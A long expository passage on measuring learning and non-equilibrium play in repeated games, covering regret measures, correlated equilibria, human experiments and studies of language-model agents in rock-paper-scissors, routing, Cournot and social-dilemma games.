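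In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) put six language models through experiments that other researchers had run with people. One was a rock-paper-scissors game in which the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Both people and models played all three about equally often, and anyone who noticed could have gained a third of a point a round by always playing rock. But players were told only that a win was worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss, not how much each was worth. The equal split may therefore reflect missing information about the payoffs, which players could learn only from the results of each round.

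The researchers also paired both groups with two simple programs for 50 rounds. The first program usually repeats its move after a win, and after a loss it switches to the move that beats its last one. The second usually switches to the move that its last one beats after a win, and after a loss it repeats its move.

| Opponent | People: wins minus losses | Language models: wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
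| First program | +2.01 | +4.50 |
| Second program | +6.42 | −6.44 |

A fixed habit explains the models' results against both programs. After a loss, the models mostly switched to the move that their last one beats. For example, a model that lost to paper with rock would usually switch to scissors. Scissors wins against the first program, which usually repeats paper, and loses to the second, which usually switches to rock. Because the same habit is the best reply to one program and the worst reply to the other, the win over the first is no evidence that the models had worked out how it played. People adapted somewhat, but a player who knew either program's rule could have finished about 30 wins ahead.

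Zheng and colleagues also varied the chance that a prisoner's dilemma would continue after each round. With their payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if that chance is at least 54 percent. When the chance rose from 50 to 75 percent, people's cooperation rose from 27 to 38 percent, while the models' stayed at 38 percent. The models did respond to wording, cooperating 16 percent of the time when the game was certain to last one round and 33 percent when it was described as having a zero chance of continuing, which is the same thing. Claude 3.5's cooperation rose from 37.5 to 100 percent with that change in wording.

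An average over the models hides how much they differed. In the game described as lasting exactly one round, o1 never cooperated, but the depth that Jia and colleagues fitted to o1-preview implies that it cooperated at least 43 percent of the time in their game. The two studies used different payoffs, prompts and versions of the model, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. All the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before. To find out whether a fitted depth or precision holds for a model in general or only for one prompt, a tester would have to fit it on some games, use it to predict the choices in others before running them, and repeat this with reworded instructions.

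## Measuring play that never settles

Agents that respond to one another can be out of equilibrium in every round, because each responds to behaviour that the others are about to change. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for a point a round. Both start with rock, then always play the move that would have beaten the other's last one. They both play paper in the second round, scissors in the third and rock again in the fourth, so they always tie. In every round, either player could have won a point by playing the next move in the cycle instead, so each has a deviation gain of 1.

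### What no learning rule can guarantee

A better learning rule would get these two to the equilibrium, but no rule of the usual kind does so in every game. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell studied "uncoupled" rules, in which a player's adjustment doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. This is a mild restriction, since people and firms seldom know one another's payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. The theorem also assumes that players adjust smoothly and without randomness, and that they respond only to current behaviour. Roughly, the result holds because an equilibrium's stability depends on how all the players' payoffs combine, while an uncoupled player takes account only of its own.

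The result changes if players have some memory and sometimes experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that remembering two rounds is then enough to reach a pure equilibrium wherever one exists. In one such procedure, each player repeats their last action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response, and otherwise picks at random. This is closer to blind search than to learning. With ten players, two actions each and one equilibrium, the players would have to play the equilibrium twice in a row by chance, which takes about a million rounds.

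Jason Milionis and colleagues published a different impossibility theorem in 2023. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives the main result: in some games, the long-run behaviour of any rule must include something other than Nash equilibria, or even approximate ones. This holds even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs. The theorem assumes that a small change in current play produces only a small change in what follows. It also requires the rule's long-run behaviour to coincide with the whole set of equilibria. In a game with one equilibrium, a rule that used all the payoffs could move everyone towards it. The difficulty arises when the rule must lead play to an equilibrium from every starting point and also leave each of several equilibria undisturbed.

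These theorems concern what a rule can guarantee in all games, so they don't excuse a failure in any particular one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that with more than three players, no simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule succeeds in all but a tiny fraction of such games. A rule that works in every game might also be too hard to compute. Under a still unproven conjecture in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), P would equal PPAD if every game had a rule that converged to equilibrium in easily computed steps. Finding equilibria would then be computationally easy, which most computer scientists doubt.

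### Two kinds of regret

If play never settles, the tester can ask whether an agent would have earned more over the whole sequence by following some other rule. Regret over time measures this, and it depends on which rules the tester allows. Write sᵗ for the profile in round *t* of *T*. Agent i's regret against one fixed action is

max over actions *a* of (1/T) Σ [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)].

Its switching regret is

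max over rules *f* of (1/T) Σ [uᵢ(f(sᵢᵗ), s₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)],

where *f* replaces each action with another, or with itself. An example is "play paper wherever I played rock, and leave the rest alone". Always playing one action is one of these rules, so switching regret is never smaller than fixed-action regret.

The two players who always tie have no regret of the first kind and a great deal of the second:

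| Round | Both play | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors | Next move in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

They earned zero. No fixed action would have done better, but replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won every round.

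Each kind of regret corresponds to a kind of equilibrium. Both kinds of equilibrium can be described using a device that picks a profile of actions at random and privately tells each player its part. If no player can gain by switching from the action it is told to play, the device's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium. If no player can gain by committing to one action before hearing from the device, the probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

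The shares of rounds in which each profile occurred can serve as the probabilities, so no real device is necessary. If every player's fixed-action regret shrinks to zero, these shares approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If every player's switching regret shrinks to zero, the shares approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players who always tie are at a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one, because a player told to play rock would know that the other was playing rock too and could win by playing paper.

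Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, describe a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000. A player who last chose action *j* switches to *k* with a probability proportional to how much they would have gained by playing *k* every time they played *j*. If everyone follows this rule, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria, though play itself may keep changing. The rule is uncoupled, so players need to know only their own payoffs.

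Friedman and colleagues tested whether people reach a correlated equilibrium without a device to coordinate them. In one of their games, the players earn nothing if they tie, and otherwise the winner gets 200 and the loser 100. The only Nash equilibrium is to mix evenly, which earns each player 100 on average. In a correlated equilibrium where the players never tie, each averages 150. People tended to avoid ties in every version of the experiment, including those that hid the opponent's actions and payoffs. They also responded strongly when they could see that another action would have earned more.

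Even perfect play produces some regret, so measured regret should be compared with a baseline. Two people who mix perfectly in rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds will each show a fixed-action regret of about 0.08 a round and a switching regret of about 0.15, because some alternative always does better by chance. Both figures fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. An action that an agent seldom plays adds little to the agent's average regret, however bad the action is. Friedman and colleagues therefore divide the regret for each action by the number of rounds in which the player chose it, rather than by the total number of rounds.

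### People in games with an unstable equilibrium

Learning theory makes a prediction that a static theory can't: two games with the same equilibrium can produce different behaviour. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, tested this with two versions of rock-paper-scissors that have a fourth action called Dumb. These are a player's payoffs in francs, the experiment's currency:

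| Result for the player | Unstable game | Stable game |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper or scissors wins | 120 | 150 |
| The same move ties | 90 | 60 |
| Rock, paper or scissors loses | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper or scissors meets Dumb | 20 | 20 |
| Dumb meets rock, paper or scissors | 90 | 90 |
| Dumb meets Dumb | 0 | 0 |

In both games, the only Nash equilibrium is to play Dumb half the time and rock, paper and scissors a sixth of the time each, which pays an average of 45 francs. The games differ in what a tie pays. In the unstable game, a tie pays more than the average of a win and a loss, so players who bunch together on one move do well and small departures from the equilibrium grow. If players choose best responses to recent play, they should drift into a cycle of rock, paper and scissors, with no Dumb and an average payoff of 90 francs. In the stable game, the same learning should lead to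 the equilibrium.

The researchers ran 12 sessions of 12 people, who met random opponents for 80 rounds. In half the sessions, 100 francs were worth $5, and in the others $2. People chose Dumb this often:

| | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Unstable game** | 37% | 26% |
| **Stable game** | 42% | 38% |

Nash equilibrium predicts that players will choose Dumb 50 percent of the time in all four treatments. Quantal response equilibrium allows anything from 25 to 50 percent, but it predicts more Dumb when pay is higher, and people played it less. Learning theory correctly predicts the least Dumb in the unstable game with high pay, where more precise responses should push players further from equilibrium. Players' stated beliefs also fit learning theory. In that treatment, round-to-round changes in beliefs were only 2 percent smaller in the second half than in the first, compared with 24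 percent smaller in the other three.

This is only a partial success for learning theory. It predicted that Dumb would disappear from the unstable game, but people played it more over time. Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and estimated a sensitivity to payoffs so low that the theory would predict a stable equilibrium in both games. From round 22 onwards, Dumb was the best response to the average of past play in all six unstable sessions, usually by 2 to 8 francs. At the high exchange rate, 8 francs is 40 cents, and the experimenters paid for only ten of the 80 rounds, so a player gave up on average at most about 5 cents a round by not playing Dumb. Weak incentives may explain as much of the gap from equilibrium as cycling does.

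Wang and Xu (2014), in *Incentive and stability in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, varied the same feature across seven versions of the game. In six of them, a loss paid nothing, a tie paid 1, and a win paid 1, 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100. In the seventh, only a win paid anything. The 504 students were split into groups of six and played 300 rounds against random members of their group. Choosing each move with equal probability is an equilibrium in all seven versions, and the only one unless a win pays the same as a tie. The standard evolutionary model predicts persistent cycles if a win pays 2 or less, but not if it pays more.

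Groups cycled from rock to paper to scissors in every version, including those where the model predicts that cycles should die out. As the prize rose, players repeated their last move less often (38 percent of the time, down from 71 percent), and groups stayed closer to the even mix. People therefore responded to the change in payoffs even though the even mix remained an equilibrium. A test that recorded only the average frequency of each move could miss both this response and the cycles.

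In a cyclic game with three moves, a person who thinks one step ahead makes the same choice as one who thinks four steps ahead. *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2012) avoided this with a game of 24 numbers arranged in a circle. A player earns a point for each other player whose number is exactly one lower, and 1 counts as one above 24. In equilibrium, everyone picks at random. The 123 students played 200 rounds in groups of two to ten.

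Players bunched together and moved round the circle, usually choosing a number four to eight places ahead of their last one. At six places a round, a group would return to its starting point every four rounds. When the researchers reversed the scoring, so that players earned points for being one below someone else, the movement reversed too. The direction therefore came from the incentive, not from a habit of counting upwards. Players also earned more than random play would have given them. Frey and Goldstone estimate that people reasoned about two steps ahead and added about half a step over a session. The extra reasoning made them go round faster but didn't bring them to the equilibrium.

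They excluded eight groups in which someone repeated one number for at least 25 rounds, but report that the results hold when those groups are included.

### Language models over many rounds

The first systematic measurements of regret in language models used GPT-4 and other models of its generation. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked models to choose a mix of actions in each round, then told them how every action would have done. The games included six standard ones with two players and 100 randomly generated ones with three or four. The models never saw the full payoff table. In most games, their average regret against a fixed action fell over time, often below that of standard learning algorithms.

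The evidence for falling regret is weaker than it sounds. Park and colleagues tested whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds and whether total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. An agent whose average regret is 0.5 + 1/t would pass both tests, even though its average regret never falls below 0.5. In some of the longest runs, which lasted 500 rounds, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as t to the power of 0.85. At that rate, doubling the length of play lowers average regret by only 10 percent. Regret also compares the model's results only with those of playing one fixed action throughout, so the two players who always tie would get a perfect score.

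GPT-4 did badly when losses were set to counter its choices. In one test, the researchers waited for the model to choose its mix of two actions, then assigned a loss of 10 to whichever it favoured. They couldn't rule out that its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The model had done well when the loss alternated between the two actions, because it detected the pattern.

Agents can also match an equilibrium on average while being far from it in nearly every round. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents chose between two roads for 40 rounds. An agent on a road with *n* drivers earned 190 − 10*n*. At the pure equilibria, nine agents take each road and everyone earns 100. The researchers gave the agents their history in eight formats, and in most formats the average number of drivers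 on each road was within 0.5 of nine.

The averages hid large swings. When the agents saw the full transcript of their earlier messages, only about 15 percent of them took the emptier road in a typical round. With 15 agents on one road and three on the other, each of the 15 earns 40, but any one of them would earn 150 by switching alone. The agents tended to react only to the last round, so many left the crowded road together and crowded the other one. If all 18 switched in every round, each would earn 10. An agent that stayed on either road while the others kept switching would average 95, so fixed-action regret would be 85. This measure would detect the cycle, although it misses the one in rock-paper-scissors.

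When the agents saw a table of past rounds instead of the transcript, about 40 percent of them took the emptier road. With a split of 11 and seven, the gain from switching falls to 30. The payoffs and the model were the same, so the format of the history caused the difference.

In a second game, Goodyear and colleagues added a third road that was never worse than the other two. When agents saw the full transcript, payoffs and everyone's choices, an average of 4.7 of the 18 took the third road. When each agent saw only a table of its own choices and how much it had lost by each, an average of 17.7 did. The second group did better partly because the researchers had already calculated what each agent could have gained, so the result shows that the model can use that information but doesn't show whether it can calculate it.

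Shortening the history a model sees can make its play worse. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4 had more regret in one changing environment when it saw only each action's total loss, which hides the order of events. Goodyear and colleagues' tables kept that order but left out the model's earlier reasoning. A tester who reports that a model failed to reach equilibrium should therefore specify what history the model saw.

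Copies of a newer model settled instead of cycling endlessly. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) placed 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 on a line of 16 positions, numbered from 0. Agents earned a reward of 12*g* at position 12, a bonus of γ at position 0, and an additional 1 for being in the same place as their neighbours. Qian published the predictions and decision rules before running the experiment. The theory under test assumed that the agents would stay spread out and that their average position would shift smoothly as *g* and γ changed.

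In all 72 runs, the agents gathered at or very near a single position. The variance of their positions never exceeded 4.85, and its median was zero, compared with 21.25 for agents spread evenly over the line. When the bonus was larger than the reward, all 20 agents sat at position 0 in every measured round. When the reward was much larger, they gathered at or near position 12. When the two were closer, repeated runs could end differently. With a bonus of 6 and a reward of 8.4, seven of the eight runs ended near the reward and one near the bonus.

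Best response predicts a sudden switch when one payoff overtakes another, so such a switch doesn't show that the agents ignored their incentives. But it affects how a tester should vary the payoffs. In a further comparison, which Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 didn't bring the agents any closer to the bonus. Cutting the reward from 8.4 to 2.4 moved all the agents to the bonus in all eight runs. A tester who had only raised the bonus would have concluded that the agents don't respond to incentives.

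Settled play doesn't have to be an equilibrium either. Qian didn't measure regret, but the payoffs allow a rough check. If being with one's neighbours is worth 1 in total, an agent in the run where agents gathered at the bonus earned 7, and could have earned 8.4 by moving alone to the reward.

Copies of one model with similar information tend to act alike at the same time. This settles play quickly when agents gain from being together, as in Qian's game, but keeps play from settling when they lose from it, as in Goodyear and colleagues' road game. Each study used only one model, so a mixture of models might behave differently in either game.

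### Inferring learning from a record of choices

Outside the laboratory, the tester often doesn't know the payoffs. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study search advertising auctions, where an advertiser's value for a click is private. Economists usually estimate such values by assuming that every bid is a best response in equilibrium. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that the advertiser has low regret against fixed bids, and they estimate its value and regret together.

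Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for an extra $20, and a lower one would have lost 5 clicks and saved $5. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most $2 to it, since it would otherwise have gained from the higher bid. Similarly, the lower bid implies that a click is worth at least $1, so any value from $1 to $2 fits the data. If the lower bid would instead have saved $15, the value would have to be at least $3 and at most $2, which is impossible, so the advertiser must have some regret. The smallest regret that fits the data is $3.33 a day, at a value of $2.33 a click.

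Low regret doesn't by itself show that an agent is learning, because an agent at equilibrium has low regret too. Both forms of regret depend only on which profiles occurred and how often, not on the order of the rounds, so evidence of learning has to come from that order. The tester can check whether regret falls from earlier to later blocks of rounds, and whether the agent moves towards actions that would have done better in the recent past. If either pattern is just as strong after the rounds are shuffled, it isn't evidence of learning.

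Regulators could use the same measure to look for collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that a pricing algorithm should pass an audit if its own data show low regret. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, two firms that keep charging the monopoly price would both fail. Either could have earned more by undercutting the other, so each firm's regret per period is about 0.34 times its Nash profit per period. They would fail even if the rival might have punished undercutting, because regret is calculated with the rival's recorded prices held fixed.

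Regret is the wrong test of whether players are at an equilibrium of a repeated game. Two patient grim-trigger players who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma are at an equilibrium, yet each has a regret of 2 points per round relative to always defecting.

The audit also depends on what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge, so the 2024 version requires the algorithm to try every price with some probability. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop this requirement and use the highest regret compatible with the data. They also explain that the audit should use a form of switching regret because a rival can manipulate a seller that has low regret only against fixed prices into charging more than the competitive price. A seller can still make a high price look like a best response by overstating its costs, so the regulator has to decide which costs are plausible.

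### Telling the causes apart

Five processes can keep agents away from equilibrium for a long time. The hardest to separate are responsive cycling and a fixed habit, since both produce regular sequences. The players who always tie might be choosing the best reply to the last move, or they might have learned to follow rock with paper whatever the payoffs. Reversing the rules, so that rock beats paper, would distinguish these two explanations. To tell noise from slow learning, the tester needs a run long enough to show whether regret levels off or keeps falling.

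When two agents play their parts of different equilibria, as in Nash's example with payoffs of −4 and −1, they may repeat the same actions for as long as each expects the other to switch. The tester should tell only one of them what the other will do, because if both find out, both may switch and again play parts of different equilibria.

| Cause | Measurement | Result that points to this cause |
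|---|---|---|
| Responsive cycling | Pair the agent with a program that repeats one move, then change the payoffs so that a different reply is best | The agent settles on the best reply both times |
| Fixed habit | Make the same change to the payoffs | The agent's sequence of moves stays the same |
| Noise | Vary the cost of errors, and check whether earlier rounds predict the next choice | Expensive errors are rarer, and earlier rounds predict nothing |
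| Slow learning | Extend the run and compare regret in successive blocks | Regret keeps falling, and the trend disappears when the rounds are shuffled |
| Parts of different equilibria | Tell one agent what the other will do | That agent switches once, and then neither has a reason to move |

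## Separating stability from good outcomes

Play can settle at an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual defection is stable but earns the two players a total of 2 points, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation, which is unstable. The deviation gain doesn't measure that difference because it includes only what an agent could gain by changing only its own action.

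An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is this game's only equilibrium and its only inefficient outcome. Both players would do better if both cooperated. The other three outcomes are efficient, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, because any change would leave the lone defector worse off.

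Pareto efficiency doesn't rank an outcome where both players get 3 points against one where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, so researchers often compare total payoffs instead. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 6/2, or 3. When the numbers are costs, researchers divide the equilibrium cost by the lowest possible cost, so 1 still means no loss.

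### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns. A wide road always takes an hour, and a narrow one takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so in equilibrium everybody uses it and the trip takes an hour.

If only a share *x* took the narrow road, the average trip would take

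x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x² hours.

This is lowest when *x* is one half, at three-quarters of an hour. The equilibrium travel time of one hour is therefore 4/3 of the optimum. Under the even split, half of the drivers would save 30 minutes and the other half would still travel for an hour, so nobody would be worse off. But the split isn't stable, because anyone on the wide road could save half an hour by switching to the narrow road, which would slow down everyone already on it.

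Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible in a road network of any size, as long as each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic.

### Reporting stability and total payoff together

A tester can sort outcomes into four cells by whether they are stable and whether they are good. Two of the examples come from Goodyear and colleagues' road game, in which 18 language-model drivers chose between two roads.

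| | High total payoff | Low total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Nine drivers on each road: 1,800, the maximum | Both players defect: 2 out of a possible 6 |
| **Unstable** | Both players cooperate: 6, the maximum | Fifteen drivers on one road and three on the other: 1,080 out of a possible 1,800 |

For a finer record, the tester can report the deviation gain alongside a score for the total payoff. The plain ratio makes a poor score because it depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma leaves all the deviation gains as they were, but the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 26/22, or 1.18. A safer score measures how far an outcome lies between a stated baseline and the best total:

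(total − baseline total) ÷ (best total − baseline total).

With mutual defection as the baseline, mutual cooperation scores 1. An outcome with one defector scores 0.75, although the cooperator gets nothing.

### What the total leaves out

Adding the players' payoffs together counts a point equally whoever receives it. In the version of chicken that Camerer discusses, two players each choose to dare or to back down. If both back down, each gets 1. If only one backs down, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. If both dare, each gets −4. The total is highest, at 3, when only one player backs down.

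A standard named after the philosopher John Rawls ranks outcomes by the worst-off player's payoff, which puts both players backing down first. Another, named after Nash, multiplies the players' gains over some baseline. If the baseline is each player's lowest payoff, −4, the product is 7 × 4 = 28 when one backs down and 5 × 5 = 25 when both do. If the baseline is zero, the products are 0 and 1, and the ranking reverses.

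The choice of standard often makes no difference. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these three standards in 1,535 two-player scenarios and found that the same outcomes ranked best under all three in 90 percent of them. The exceptions were all versions of the game of chicken. The agreement was this high partly because all the games were symmetric. When one player has much more to gain than the other, the highest total and the fairest division will conflict more often.

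The players' total payoff also leaves out anyone who isn't a player. The firms in Tran and Yu's pricing market earn the most together when they charge their customers the monopoly price. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a similar case, a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. The payoffs in its two-player example match those of two firms that have no costs and sell at a price of 15 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 5. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro started at 5 and cut their output to 3.75 each by the fifth round.

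Yao and colleagues call the second outcome the social optimum because it maximises the agents' total payoff. If we also count the buyers, whose gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, the comparison changes:

| | Each firm produces 5 | Each firm produces 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 7.50 |
| Firms' total profit | 50 | 56.25 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 28.13 |
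| Firms and buyers together | 100 | 84.38 |

The firms gained 6.25 and the buyers lost about 22, so the agents' cooperation moved the two groups' combined total further from its maximum of 112.5.

The other game in the study has the same problem. Agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each pays its bid and gets a proportional share. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity, worth 1, and is left with 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but is left with 0.9. Yao and colleagues motivate the game with Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis's theorem that selfish bidding achieves at least three-quarters of the maximum efficiency.

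That theorem concerns the value users get from the network before they pay for it. In this example the value is 2 at any pair of equal bids, so the equilibrium is fully efficient by that measure. After payment, the agents keep only 1 of a possible 2 in equilibrium. This is below three-quarters, so the bound can't apply to what they keep. Lower bids only move money from the network's operator to the bidders.

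The bidders' prompt also told them how to cooperate. It explained that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids by the same factor, advised them to signal cooperation by bidding well below the equilibrium, and told them to punish anyone who exploited this. When a different prompt asked only for the highest payoff in the current round, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium. So although the bidding experiment is good evidence that Gemini Pro can carry out a plan to cooperate, it is weak evidence that the model would come up with one on its own.

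### When several equilibria pass the test

In a stag hunt, a good outcome and a poor one are both stable. Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, had students in Prague play a version in which two players get 80 Czech koruna each if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 10, and a player who hunts a hare always gets 50. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 160/100, or 1.6. The deviation gain is zero at both equilibria, so the tester has to record separately which one the players reached.

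Two criteria for predicting this disagree here. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it pays every player more than the other equilibria do, which favours the stag. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure about the other. To apply it in a game with two players and two actions, multiply what each player would lose by deviating alone:

both hunt the stag: (80 − 50) × (80 − 50) = 900

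both hunt hares: (50 − 10) × (50 − 10) = 1,600

The hare equilibrium has the larger product, so it is risk dominant. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if a player thinks the other will hunt it with probability above 4/7, so a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should hunt hares.

In the experiment, 48 percent of the students chose the stag. If we paired all the students at random, 23 percent of pairs would reach the better equilibrium, 27 percent would reach the worse one, and the rest would reach neither. A combined attainment rate of 50 percent would not distinguish between these equilibria. When the payoff from the hare was only 30, so that the stag met both criteria, almost 80 percent chose the stag.

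People can also switch to a different equilibrium even when their incentives stay the same. In *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) studied games with several equilibria that all players would rank in the same order. Players began at the poor equilibria but coordinated on better ones when the experimenters charged a fee that made the poor ones lose money.

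An optional fee can improve coordination because someone who chooses to pay probably expects to earn it back, and the other players can infer this. Theorists call this reasoning forward induction. But coordination also improved when everyone had to pay, even though a compulsory fee lowers every payoff by the same amount and so leaves the incentives unchanged. Cachon and Camerer conclude that players expect one another to avoid strategies that always lose money.

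The effect seems to be limited. According to Rydval and Ortmann, the compulsory fee worked in a game where payoffs depended on the group's median effort, but not in one where they depended on the lowest effort and a single cautious player could spoil the result. In their own stag hunt, they subtracted 60 from every payoff, so that choosing the hare meant a certain loss of 10. The share choosing the stag rose from 48 to 58 percent, just above the 4/7 (about 57 percent) at which the stag becomes the better choice. When they tripled the stakes, a similar subtraction had no effect. They suggest that the larger possible loss from hunting the stag alone, now 150, offset players' wish to avoid a certain loss.

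### Language models in stories and in tables

Cobben and colleagues built their scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. They used GPT-5.1 to fit the risks to six kinds of game and write a story for each. They then had 15 language models play both sides of every game and counted how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | Best total reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
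| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination (both want to match) | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

Over all the scenarios the rate was 61 percent. The other 39 percent include different kinds of failure. Two models that both defect in a prisoner's dilemma have reached an equilibrium with a low total payoff. Two that choose different options in the battle of the sexes aren't at an equilibrium, because either could do better by switching while the other stayed put. A developer might try to fix the first with new incentives and the second by letting the models talk to each other.

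Some of the successes also depended little on the story. In coordination games, the models mostly picked the first option listed, which works well when two copies of a model see the same list. In a version with explicit payoffs, randomising the order of the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average.

The averages combine very different results from different models. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the cooperative outcome 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. In one scenario, a defence minister asks whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate work on them, while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

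Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, Nash play rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, while the rate of reaching the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. When the researchers removed the stories, leaving only the payoffs, the models played the Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma 91 percent of the time on average.

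Removing the story and keeping only the payoff numbers makes the players' incentives clearer, but it also removes reasons to cooperate that the payoffs never included. The weapons story mentions a frightened public and the danger of accidental strikes, so a model that recommends limits may be weighing harm to people who aren't players in the game. The roles in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's environmental games may also have given agents aims that the payoff table left out.

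### A mistake or a disposition?

A model that cooperates in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma fails the equilibrium test but helps produce the highest combined payoff. If it cooperated because it failed to see that defecting yields a higher payoff, it will probably make mistakes that lower its payoff in other games too. If it understands the game but gives weight to the other player's payoff, as people with social preferences do, its developer might welcome this, though other agents could exploit it.

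One way to tell these apart is to instruct the model to maximise its own points and see whether it can. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in four games where selfish play lowers the players' combined points: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In single-shot play, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

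In the prisoner's dilemma stories of Cobben and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the cooperative outcome 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 59 percent of the time. Both models can find the selfish action when asked to, so their cooperation in the stories probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the game. The two studies differ in their prompts, payoffs and instructions, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. Numerical payoffs alone probably don't explain the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because adding them to the stories hardly changed its play.

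GPT-4o, by contrast, cooperated about half the time in most of the CoopEval games, despite instructions to maximise its own points. Randomising is a mistake when one action is dominant, but Tewolde and colleagues found examples where GPT-4o identified the dominant action in its written reasoning and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

Cobben and colleagues looked for motives in about 12,000 written explanations from four models. Reasoning about total welfare was 21 percentage points more common in explanations that led to the best outcome, and reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. This is consistent with a disposition, but the comparison pools models and games, so the pattern could arise because the models that cooperate most also write about welfare most.

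A more direct test would keep the model's own payoffs fixed and change what its cooperation does for others. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 or 2 points and raises the other player's by 3 or 4. The tester could set the other player's payoffs so that they don't depend on the model's choice. This would remove the reason to cooperate for a model that cared about the other player, but not for one that misread its own payoffs. Another version would have cooperation help the other player but harm people outside the game, as in a cartel.

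Whether others can exploit the disposition is a separate question. In CoopEval's games, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models with each other, the rate of reaching the best total fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

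A conditional cooperator is harder to exploit. In one of the Cournot games, Yao and colleagues forced one agent to raise its output from 3.75 to 5.625, its most profitable deviation. The other agent responded by producing 5, slightly more than its best response of about 4.7. It returned to 3.75 after they made the first agent cut its output to 2.5. To find out whether a model is generally this hard to exploit, a tester would need to try many opponents, including ones that defect only occasionally or only in the last round.

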